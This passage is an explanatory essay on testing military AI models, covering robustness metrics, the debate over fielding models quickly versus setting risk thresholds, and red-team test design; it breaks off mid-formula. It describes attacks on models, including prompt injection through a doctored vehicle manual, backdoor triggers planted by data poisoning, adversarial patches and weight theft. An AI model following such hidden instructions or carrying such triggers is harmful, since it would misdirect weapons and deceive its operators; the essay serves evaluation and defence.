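# Testing large AI models against attack and jamming in military use, and what such tests can prove

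## What is tested, and against which threats

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging that evidence against stated criteria. Armed forces have long-established methods for testing most of their equipment, from radios to fighter aircraft, but large AI models, which have billions of learned parameters, are a recent addition. These models help staffs find targets and draw up plans, and they steer vehicles, in places where an opponent is trying to make them fail. The opponent can paint a vehicle to confuse a camera, plant false material in a model's training data, or jam a radio link with noise. Testers therefore have to find out how well a model does its job and how much of that performance remains under interference.

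### The models and their military uses

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or codes that stand for pieces of words, into output numbers, such as a score for "truck" or a probability for each possible next word. It does this by multiplying and adding the inputs using further numbers, called parameters. For example, a formula that scores an object as *a* × length + *b* × height + *c* has three parameters. During training, a program sets the parameters by comparing the model's outputs with the right answers over very many examples and shifting each parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Large models work in the same way, with simple non-linear steps between layers of such sums. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and developers have since mostly stopped publishing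 the figure. A foundation model is a large model that its developer has trained on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. No line of code in such a model defines a truck. Whatever the model has learned about trucks is spread over its parameters, and a tester cannot uncover it by inspection alone.

One military system that uses such models is the Maven Smart System, a US command platform developed by Palantir. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Users identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the results in a single interface (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). Some of Maven's models detect objects in drone video (The Vanguard USA, *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*). These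 need not be very large. Others are commercial large language models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief on how Maven's users compare OpenAI's ChatGPT with xAI's Grok.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports an official's statement that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. This figure measures speed, not how many of the identifications were correct. At that pace, even one wrong identification in a hundred would mean three or four wrong targets a day, unless a person caught them.

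Large models have also begun to direct vehicles. In February 2026 the American start-up Scout AI released a film of its software, Fury, running a strike in central California. Jacobs describes the strike in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, drawing on a report in *Wired*. An operator entered a command phrase. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. These smaller models sent commands to the software that drove the vehicle and flew the drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one flew into an unarmed truck and detonated an explosive charge.

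The accounts differ on the role people played. Jacobs writes that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention, and a funding announcement in Intelligence Community News describes a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". In its own release, Scout AI (2026) says that Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval and kept a human operator in the loop for supervision. Both versions may be true, since a person can approve a plan and watch it unfold without intervening. But a supervisor who can stop the drone is part of the system, so tests of the system have to cover that supervision too. Neither Jacobs nor Scout AI says how many attempts came before the successful one, so the film shows that the chain of models can work but not how often it does.

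Size explains the division of labour between the large model and the smaller ones. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes and needs several specialised processors, while one with 10 billion takes up 20 gigabytes and fits on a computer that a vehicle can carry. The large model runs in a secure cloud or on an isolated computer on site, according to the investment-research firm Sacra, and the smaller ones run on the vehicles. This layout determines much of what jamming can do to the system.

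### Accuracy, robustness and security

Suppose that a drone's model has to decide whether an image contains a truck. Testers collect *n* labelled images, x₁ to xₙ, that resemble what the drone will see in service. They write c(x) = 1 if the model's answer for image x is right and c(x) = 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the average performance over these expected inputs:

A = (1/n) × [c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ)]

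Robustness requires one more ingredient, a set D of permitted disturbances, for example all changes that move no pixel by more than one step of brightness. An image now counts as right only if the model answers correctly under every disturbance in D, which is to say under the worst of them:

R = (1/n) × [w(x₁) + w(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)], where w(x) is the smallest value that c(x + d) takes for any d in D

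Because D includes the case of no disturbance, R can never exceed A. But it can be far below A, as a toy detector shows.

For example, a detector works on grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel with a brightness between 0 and 255. It adds up the brightness of one half of the pixels, subtracts the brightness of the other half, adds a constant, and labels the image "truck" if the total is above zero. It classifies 98 of 100 test images correctly, so A = 0.98. For each of those 98 images, the total is between 500 and 5,000 points from zero.

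Suppose random noise moves every pixel up or down by one step. The 10,000 changes mostly cancel out, and their sum is typically about 100, the square root of 10,000. That is far too small to push a total of 500 past zero, so the detector still gets about 98 images right. An opponent who chooses the changes can make them all push the total in the same direction. A person still sees the same picture, because no pixel has moved by more than one step in 255. But the total has moved by 10,000 points (leaving aside pixels that were already fully black or white), which makes every right answer wrong and brings R to 0.

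The same detector scores R = 0.98 if D permits changes to at most 100 pixels, because these can move the total by only 100 points. A robustness figure therefore cannot be interpreted unless the tester states D. Real models are more complicated than one long sum, but they contain many sums over many inputs, and small changes that push the same way can add up in them too. Testers cannot try every disturbance in D on a large model, so they search for damaging ones. The R they report is an upper estimate, because the search may have missed a worse disturbance.

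Security is performance against an opponent who adapts, so the tester no longer chooses D. If the drone's makers train the detector to withstand faint changes of brightness, the opponent can instead throw a net over the truck, put out a decoy or attack the training data. No single formula captures this. The result depends on how many tries the opponent gets, who moves last and what the opponent knows. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has the model's parameters and black-box if the attacker sees only its answers.

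Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use "safety" as systems engineers do, to mean preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways. A drone might recognise every truck correctly, even under attack, and still be unsafe because it detonates with a bystander next to the truck. They argue that AI developers have loosened "safety" and related terms, such as "red-teaming" and "safety case", until the words signal compliance with defence standards that nobody has met. Even if they are only partly right, a claim to have tested a model for "safety" may refer to almost anything.

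### What the tests check

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, while validating it means checking that it fulfils its purpose in real use. Fury's specification, for example, might state that no drone receives an order to strike before the commander has approved the plan. Engineers can verify that by examining the software and trying to provoke a violation. The system could pass that check and still fail validation if a tired commander, with half a minute and a blurred video feed, would not notice that the plan names the wrong truck.

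Learned models make it harder to keep verification and validation distinct. Nobody can define a truck in terms of pixels, so the specification for the drone's model tends to be statistical, such as recognising 95 percent of the trucks in an agreed set of images. Verification then means measuring A. The question that matters most to a soldier is whether those images resemble the battlefield, which is a question of validation.

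US forces split testing into two stages, described in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the Department of the Air Force. Developmental testing helps engineers design the system and verifies that it meets its technical specifications, from single components to the integrated whole. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. For an aircraft, the stages do not overlap. A design that fails goes back to the engineers, and one that passes both stages goes to the squadrons. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence, which had worked for most Air Force weapons for some 70 years, fails for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions that their training data did not represent, so their developers have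 to keep retraining and retesting them.

Developmental testing of Fury would include running its truck detector on thousands of labelled images and checking that the orders Fury generates are valid for each make of vehicle. In an operational test, soldiers with no connection to the company would run the mission at night or in dust while another unit put out decoys and jammed the radios. The California demonstration used real hardware on real terrain, but the target was an unarmed truck and no opponent appears in the published accounts.

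The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, makes its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for judging whether the weapons that office oversees have met standards for rigorous testing "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". A high A cannot show that a weapon meets this standard, because A measures performance without interference.

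### How opponents attack the model

Much of what an opponent can do to an AI system works against any computer system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that network break-ins, compromised suppliers and insiders may pose an even larger risk than novel attacks on models. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only graver consequences when someone exploits the old ones. This is persuasive for attacks that come through a network, but less so for a truck painted to fool the model, because the paint reaches the model through its own camera and doesn't have to get past a firewall. The National Academies committee also notes that an opponent can still use camouflage and deception where cyber defences are strong.

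In the toy example, the attacker slightly alters the data between the sensor and the model, which changes the model's answer. This requires access to the data stream, which a military network ought to prevent. A physical patch does not require that access, because the opponent paints or sticks a pattern on the object itself and the drone photographs it. In the best-known experiment, which the National Academies cite, alterations to a stop sign caused a classifier to label it a speed limit sign. A patch is harder to design than a digital alteration because it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Testers have to photograph it under all those conditions before they can measure how well it works.

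Prompt injection is specific to models that read text. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream, and nothing in its design firmly separates them. An opponent can hide instructions in a document that the model will process, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Maven takes in millions of pages a day, presumably including many that US forces did not write. Fury gives an opponent a narrower opening through the technical documentation of each vehicle. Scout AI says that Fury's orchestrator reads this documentation and then generates commands in the vehicle's own format. A doctored manual could therefore, in principle, influence what a drone does.

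Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning or when its developer retrains it on fresh data from the field. The opponent plants examples that teach the model a response useful to the opponent. With a backdoor, one form of poisoning, the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, perhaps a particular marking on a roof, and then gives the wrong answer. The opponent can do this without changing the labels on the training examples, so checking the labels won't expose it. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happens to be in the test set, and the National Academies committee calls it intractable to test for every possible trigger. It recommends software that monitors the model in use for signs of degraded performance. Testers can then plant a simulated backdoor and see whether the software detects it. Scout AI's starting point illustrates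 the problem. Jacobs reports that the company adapts foundation models of the kind that large cloud companies build, which suggests that much of the data behind Fury was never handled by the company.

Finally, an opponent may steal the model. The Atlantic Council lists espionage and hacking against model weights among the ways to attack military AI. Theft causes no errors by itself, but it gives a black-box opponent white-box access. The opponent can then rehearse patches and other alterations on a private copy for as long as necessary before using them. A drone that carries its own 10-billion-parameter model can also come down on the opponent's side of the front, where the model could be recovered. A related technique, model inversion, needs only the model's answers. An attacker submits many inputs and uses the answers to reconstruct some of the training data, which gives clues to the model's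 weak spots.

Testers usually report the outcome of such attacks as an attack success rate, which depends heavily on what they count. Suppose a red team, a group assigned to attack the system, sets itself 20 hostile goals and makes five attempts at each. Ten attempts succeed, each on a different goal. The attack success rate is 10 percent if testers count attempts and 50 percent if they count goals. The rate per goal is more relevant when an opponent can try again without penalty.

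### How jamming reaches the model

Jamming means transmitting energy to drown out a radio link, a radar or a navigation signal. Spoofing means transmitting a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Neither requires any knowledge of AI. The National Academies committee defines "AI corruption" broadly, to include both deliberate interference and environmental accidents, such as heavy rain or fog that distorts sensor data. Both can affect the model in much the same way, but their statistics differ because a jammer's crew chooses when to interfere.

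Jamming affects a model most directly by degrading its sensor data. A jammed radar returns noise along with real echoes, so a model that learned from clean returns receives inputs unlike any in its training. The National Academies warn that even a little extra noise in a sensor's data, too faint for a person to see, can confuse a model, and that models cannot reliably detect when their inputs differ from what they were trained on. The Fury software relies mainly on simple cameras and does without radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*. This avoids part of the problem, because radio noise does not obscure a camera's view. But it does damage video sent by radio to another vehicle or to the commander, who may see frozen frames and smeared blocks where the truck should be. Smoke, glare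 and lasers can also interfere with the cameras themselves.

Jamming can also cut the vehicle's link to a remote model or human operator. Commercial AI services commonly depend on a constant, fast connection, which the National Academies found cannot be assumed in most Air Force operational environments, especially in a crisis or war. Scout AI combines large and small models to address this problem. Sacra says this allows the vehicles to operate where communications are degraded and the cloud is out of reach, but that is a description of the design, not a test result. Without the link, the smaller models can at best continue with the last plan they received. The large model cannot revise that plan, and the operator cannot recall the drone. An accuracy figure obtained with everything connected therefore doesn't apply once the link is lost. Testers need separate figures for the small models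 working alone and for the intermediate case in which orders still arrive, but late or in fragments.

The remaining route of attack is through position and time data, which most military equipment gets from navigation satellites such as GPS. A drone that loses its position may search the wrong stretch of road and find a truck there. A strike could then hit the wrong vehicle, even though the recognition model correctly identified it as a truck. Spoofing is worse than jamming here because a jammed receiver can report that it has no signal, while a spoofed one keeps supplying a false position with no sign of a fault. Timing errors are less obvious. Fury's orchestrator merges video, vehicle data and command data into one running picture, so it needs the time of each observation. If two drones watch the same truck moving at 15 metres a second and their clocks have drifted two seconds apart, their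 reports place it at two points 30 metres apart, and the merged picture may show two trucks.

The war in Ukraine has made GPS jamming and communications blackouts routine, and the Atlantic Council expects them to matter more as NATO comes to rely on AI in its command systems. It adds that in systems this complex, hostile interference is hard to tell from ordinary malfunction. An opponent can also use jamming to make an attack on the model more likely to succeed. Once the link is down, the 10-billion-parameter model on the drone has to assess the target without the large model or the supervising operator, either of which might have caught a painted patch that fools the smaller model. Testers will not observe that failure if they test jamming and patches separately.

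## Two opposed views: field quickly, or keep general-purpose models out

A test that combines jamming with painted patches, with soldiers operating the system and a unit playing the opponent, takes months to prepare and run. The Pentagon's leaders argue that US forces should use the newest models during those months because they will learn more by using them than by waiting. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that nobody should field a model until it meets a risk limit set in advance. They expect many of today's models, especially general-purpose ones, to fail to meet it.

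### The case for fielding quickly

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He presents military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future and be won by whoever learns faster. He tells his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend.

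Hegseth orders the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, to arrange with suppliers for forces to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He also makes this a primary criterion for buying models in future. The order doesn't require every unit to change its model each month, and it doesn't name a test that a new model must pass before deployment. His reason is that commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, a year-long test has a drawback that its results don't show, because soldiers receive an approved model that is a year behind the one civilians use.

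The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting rules, limits on data sharing and authorisations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it runs on a government network). A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any such requirement not set by statute. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats these barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

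The board cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that Congress requires by law. It could in principle waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which sets a standard of realistic testing against an opponent, because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants to rewrite the directive. He told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating" because of what opponents can now do and what US forces learned in Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

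The argument for these orders is that delay also causes casualties. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of buying a system that doesn't work, and operational risk is the danger soldiers face if they have to fight without the systems they need. A single authorisation to operate can take 12 to 18 months, according to an article in the national-security publication War on the Rocks that otherwise criticises the policy.

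Using a model in the field can also reveal faults that tests miss. The Department of War wants continuous field experiments, in which soldiers try a model, report back within days and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that the United States could plausibly leapfrog China this way, through faster learning and "faster replacement of what does not work". The National Academies committee's point about conditions missing from the training data also supports the argument for fielding models quickly.

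A simple inequality shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a new model is harmful with probability *p* and useful otherwise, and that a full test takes *t* months and always tells which it is. A useful model brings a benefit of *b* a month. A harmful one does damage of *c* a month until its users notice, which takes them *T* months. Fielding at once is then better than testing first if

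(1 − p) × b × t > p × c × T

For example, suppose the chance of a harmful model is 20 percent, the test takes six months, and *b* and *c* are equal. If soldiers notice the fault within half a month, the left side is 4.8 and the right side is 0.1, so fielding at once is much better. If the fault stays hidden for two years, both sides are 4.8 and fielding at once has no advantage. If the damage is instead ten times the benefit, fielding at once is worse when the fault stays hidden for more than about ten weeks.

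The case for fielding models quickly is strong where users soon notice errors, such as when a model wrongly summarizes a document they know. It is much weaker for problems that can go unnoticed, such as a hidden backdoor or a misidentified truck that nobody inspects after the strike. A weakness to jamming may not appear until US forces face an opponent who jams.

President Trump's orders emphasize testing more than Hegseth's do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its demanding definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which covers jamming that the designers never planned for. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence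 agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard testing methods. He also wants a test range for national-security AI, if Congress provides the money.

The article in War on the Rocks attributes the one-month deadline to this memorandum too, but the published text contains none. Its complaint that no office has the job of assurance is better supported, because Trump names the officials who are to write the test methods but no office that must apply them to each new model.

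### The case for a threshold first

Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea that a race with China excuses the United States from setting risk thresholds. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial reactors. In Starr's account, a society decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology, and engineers then measure the risk and show whether it stays below that threshold. Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and he believed that Truman had been right to use the bomb.

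Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which he took to be about the normal risk of daily life. His design target was 10⁻⁸, or one death a year among 100 million people. The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote converts this target to 0.1 deaths per million, which would be 10⁻⁷, so one of the two figures must be wrong. They don't propose either number for military AI, but they adopt Starr's order of work, which is to set the limit first and then turn to the system.

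They give safety integrity levels (SIL) as a modern example. Engineers use these levels to state how often a protective function may fail when it is needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures in 10,000 demands | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
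| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1 to 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure. Suppose a drone has a software check that must stop a strike if a bystander is next to the truck. A bystander is there on one mission in 20, and the government will tolerate one such strike in 100,000 missions. The check is therefore needed on 5,000 of those missions and may fail on only one of them, or 0.02 percent of the time. That is a risk reduction factor of 5,000, which requires SIL 3. A check that relied on a detector with 98 percent accuracy would fail 100 times too often, even with no opponent present.

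The safety case comes only after that. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of reversing the order. Google DeepMind, for instance, uses "safety case" for something that helps set a safety target, when it should show that the system meets one. They make a similar complaint about general benchmarks. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and nobody certifies vehicles in general. A commander can therefore learn very little from a model's score on puzzles about how well it will select targets.

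They also argue that training a model for general tasks gives it more ways to fail. A truck detector can miss a truck or report one that isn't there. A general-purpose model that translates intercepted calls, summarises reports and drafts strike plans can go wrong at any of these tasks and carry an error from one into the next. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Israeli forces in Gaza, who have used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models perform poorly in Arabic. The output may then feed other software that recommends targets. If each of five steps is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and nobody catches the errors, the whole chain is right about 77 percent of the time.

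Khlaaf and Myers West argue that commercial models are a security risk because companies do not keep the models they sell to armed forces separate from those they sell to everyone else. An opponent can therefore study a closely related model, or interfere with data and parameters long before they reach a military network. They cite the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. A model that the military trains on its own data and keeps on its own network gives an opponent less to study and fewer suppliers to corrupt.

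A defender of quick fielding will compare the model with what it replaces. The most recent public figures date from 2024 and come from evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to War on the Rocks. Nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has closed since. But the analysts also failed 16 percent of the time, which is too often even for SIL 1. The comparison is rough, because these levels apply to protective functions and not to image analysts. Even so, a threshold strict enough to exclude the model might also exclude the analysts it would assist.

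Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails differently from humans and less predictably. This is a good reason to hold a model to a stricter standard, but not to ignore the comparison. Analysts make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may notice them, but a fault in a shared model recurs at every headquarters that uses it. An opponent who discovers the fault can exploit it at all of them.

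The time needed to set thresholds is a harder problem for their view. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, and wars will be fought in the meantime. Barring every model until its threshold is set would in practice ban these models for a generation. They reply that fielding models hastily may itself put the United States at a disadvantage, because opponents will exploit the models' weaknesses. In terms of the inequality, they believe that harmful models are common, that the damage is great and that users are slow to notice it. They support this mainly with known vulnerabilities and reports from Gaza, since no public data measure any of the three for US forces.

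### The testing office and the eight vendors

Both sides cite the 2025 cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent judge of whether new weapons work. In a memo of 27 May, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems. He cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. This roughly halved its staff, which had numbered 94 according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and was expected to save more than $300 million a year.

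In a June 2026 report summarised by Military Times, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts instead. It found a steeper fall, from 126 to 30, before a rise to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes on the testing office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staffing cut does not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

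The GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it confirmed no case in which one had. Hegseth's supporters can fairly point to that, although a smaller testing office is also less likely to find such a case. The office's own staff told the auditors that it lacked expertise in overseeing electronic warfare, which is the finding most relevant to jamming. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the money wasted on faulty weapons will far exceed the savings from the cuts.

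By August 2026 the office had also taken its public reports off its website, and readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since the reports describe in detail what doesn't work, but the law already provides for it. Whenever the office classifies a report, it must give Congress an unclassified version, as two senior Democrats on the armed services committees point out in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

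While the office shrank, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026, according to War on the Rocks. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists the eight as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon left out Anthropic, which had tried to restrict how the military could use its Claude models.

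Advocates of speed see having eight vendors as a source of competition and an end to the "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" that the White House memorandum blames on earlier administrations. Sceptics object that eight vendors produce more models than anyone can check. If each vendor released a new model every three months, evaluators would face 32 a year, or about one every 11 days. The real number may be lower, because some of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud services.

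The most effective reply to the Pentagon comes from people who share its goal of fast adoption. The War on the Rocks article praises the removal of old barriers but argues that poor testing will slow adoption, because soldiers bypass tools they don't trust. It also reports that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has said nothing about their status. Advocates of learning through use especially need those results, because their method works only if someone collects the evidence and acts on it.

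### Purpose-built models and the data they need

If general-purpose models are too risky, the obvious alternative is to train models for single military tasks. The strongest objection is that the training data is hard to get. A truck detector needs many thousands of labelled images of trucks in wartime conditions, including under nets, in smoke and through a damaged video link. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon often cannot use even the data from its own operations to train AI, because its contracts with vendors don't secure the rights.

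Hegseth is more optimistic about the supply of data. His strategy for the Department of War lists operational data from two decades of combat as an American advantage that no other military can replicate. He ordered every part of the department to deliver catalogues of its data within 30 days and to justify any refusal to share within seven days. These orders would help the builders of specialised models as much as anyone. But an internal order cannot by itself change a contract that leaves the data with the vendor. Much of the data also presumably comes from campaigns against insurgents who could not jam on a large scale, so it may contain few examples of what a detector would encounter in a war with China or Russia.

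Relying only on military data is even harder for language models, because no armed force has written anything close to the amount of text that companies use to train their large models. A model trained only on military documents would probably read and reason much less well. The practical alternative is to adapt a commercial model. The White House memorandum allows agencies to do that, or to build their own, where "security or mission limitations" rule out a commercial product. Adaptation can make a model fit the task better, but it does little to reduce supply-chain risk, because somebody else still trained the original model.

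A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee good performance either. Maven's 60 percent score was for identifying objects, a narrow task, and the classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign was also a narrow model. But narrow models offer fewer routes of attack and are simpler to test. Instructions hidden in a document cannot affect a detector that reads no text, and testers can count its misses and false alarms.

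Khlaaf and Myers West therefore have the stronger case when the task is detecting trucks from a drone, if the labelled images exist. The advocates of speed have the stronger case when the task is sorting through millions of pages a day, because no purpose-built model of similar ability seems to be available and a person can still check the result. The two sides disagree about the tasks in between, such as using a general-purpose model to suggest targets or plan a strike. On Khlaaf and Myers West's premises, using an unsuitable model for those tasks is unacceptable even when no suitable tool exists.

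The Pentagon is pushing general-purpose models closer to the fighting. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a later strategy calls for large language models that run directly on warships and with Marine units and keep working when an opponent jams or cuts communications. The strategy repeats Hegseth's judgement that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

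### What Congress and the Pentagon had done by late 2026

Congress has given both views some support. *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026) explains that Section 1513 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to bind contractors to it. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and accidental exposure of data, so it addresses part of Khlaaf and Myers West's worry about suppliers. It deals with how companies protect their models, not how well those models perform in combat.

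The House version of the act for fiscal year 2027, published in May 2026, has provisions that support each view. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* describes a framework for deploying new models rapidly and a programme to report and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The reporting programme would also help the case for speed, because it could reveal faults sooner. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* about the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology.

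In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill covering companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, these companies would have to report the theft of model weights and similar incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn much more about what its suppliers know, but a company can report only the faults it has found, and it may never have tested its model under jamming.

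The Pentagon has asked industry for an evaluation system of its own with government-defined benchmarks, and the National Security Agency has taken a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. None of these measures, as described, sets a failure rate that a model must stay below before soldiers use it. In late 2026 House and Senate negotiators were still working on the final act for 2027, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

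## The view that realistic red teaming can supply the evidence

Many professional weapons testers think a commander can have good evidence about an AI model before soldiers depend on it. In this they agree with neither the Pentagon's leaders nor Khlaaf and Myers West. They think such evidence is scarce because few people have tested these models with the methods that armed forces already use for radios and aircraft, which call for well-designed experiments and realistic attacks.

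Karen O'Brien (2025) argues for better experiments in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*. She is a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center and now works for a defence contractor. She notes that for more than a decade the Pentagon's operational testing office has asked for designed experiments, in which testers vary conditions according to a plan and collect enough data to tell a real difference from chance. The office repeated this request in manuals from December 2024, one of which covers only AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Companies and universities mostly test large language models (LLMs) on benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of questions. O'Brien thinks benchmarks are useful for comparing models but says a sound military test can do without them.

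The case for realistic attacks comes from Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, starts from cybersecurity, where the Pentagon tests systems in six established phases. In the first three, testers work out what security the system needs, map where an opponent could attack and look for weaknesses. In the last three, they attack it. For AI, Bastian finds only rough versions of the first three phases and nothing for the last three.

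### A test campaign from start to finish

A brigade's staff might want a system that answers questions from the brigade's files, such as whether a certain bridge can carry a loaded truck. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the files for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. O'Brien builds her method around this technique.

The testers first define the mission and the opponent. In this test, the model's answer determines whether a supply convoy uses the bridge, and the officer who asks has two minutes to check it. The opponent can plant a false report in the files and jam the link to the server that runs the model.

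The campaign also depends on how much the testers may see. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) compares a model that the government builds, and can test throughout development, with a finished product that it can only accept or reject. Its example of a finished product is a small drone for searching disaster sites, whose onboard language model turns text messages into flight commands. The buyer knows nothing about the model or its training data. Testers can still check whether the drone correctly interprets both parts of an order to turn left after 50 feet, whether it responds fast enough, and whether it avoids acting on an impossible order, such as one to fly through debris.

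Next the testers choose the factors, meaning anything that might change the result, and the levels for each one. O'Brien finds factors in the users, their tasks, the documents, the system and the answers. Users may be novices or experts, and they make typing errors and use jargon. Documents may be clean text or poor scans, and some are obsolete or contradict one another.

O'Brien also wants questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models. Training on human feedback makes models too ready to agree with the user. Some questions should therefore contain a false assertion for the model to correct, and others should ask for something that isn't in the files, so that the right answer is "I don't know". A model may also have learned a fact in only one direction. For example, it may correctly answer which unit guards a bridge, but not which bridge that unit guards. Testers can ask both questions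 and compare the answers.

For the brigade's system, the testers might settle on five factors with two levels each:

| Factor | Easier level | Harder level |
|---|---|---|
| User | Experienced | Novice |
| Question | Makes no false assertion | Makes a false assertion |
| Documents | Clean text | Poor scans |
| False report in the files | Absent | Planted |
| Link to the server | Good | Degraded |

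The designed experiment then determines how many questions to ask and under which conditions. Suppose the testers want to notice if a factor lowers the share of right answers from 90 to 80 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of catching a real fall. A common rule of thumb gives the number of questions needed at each level:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

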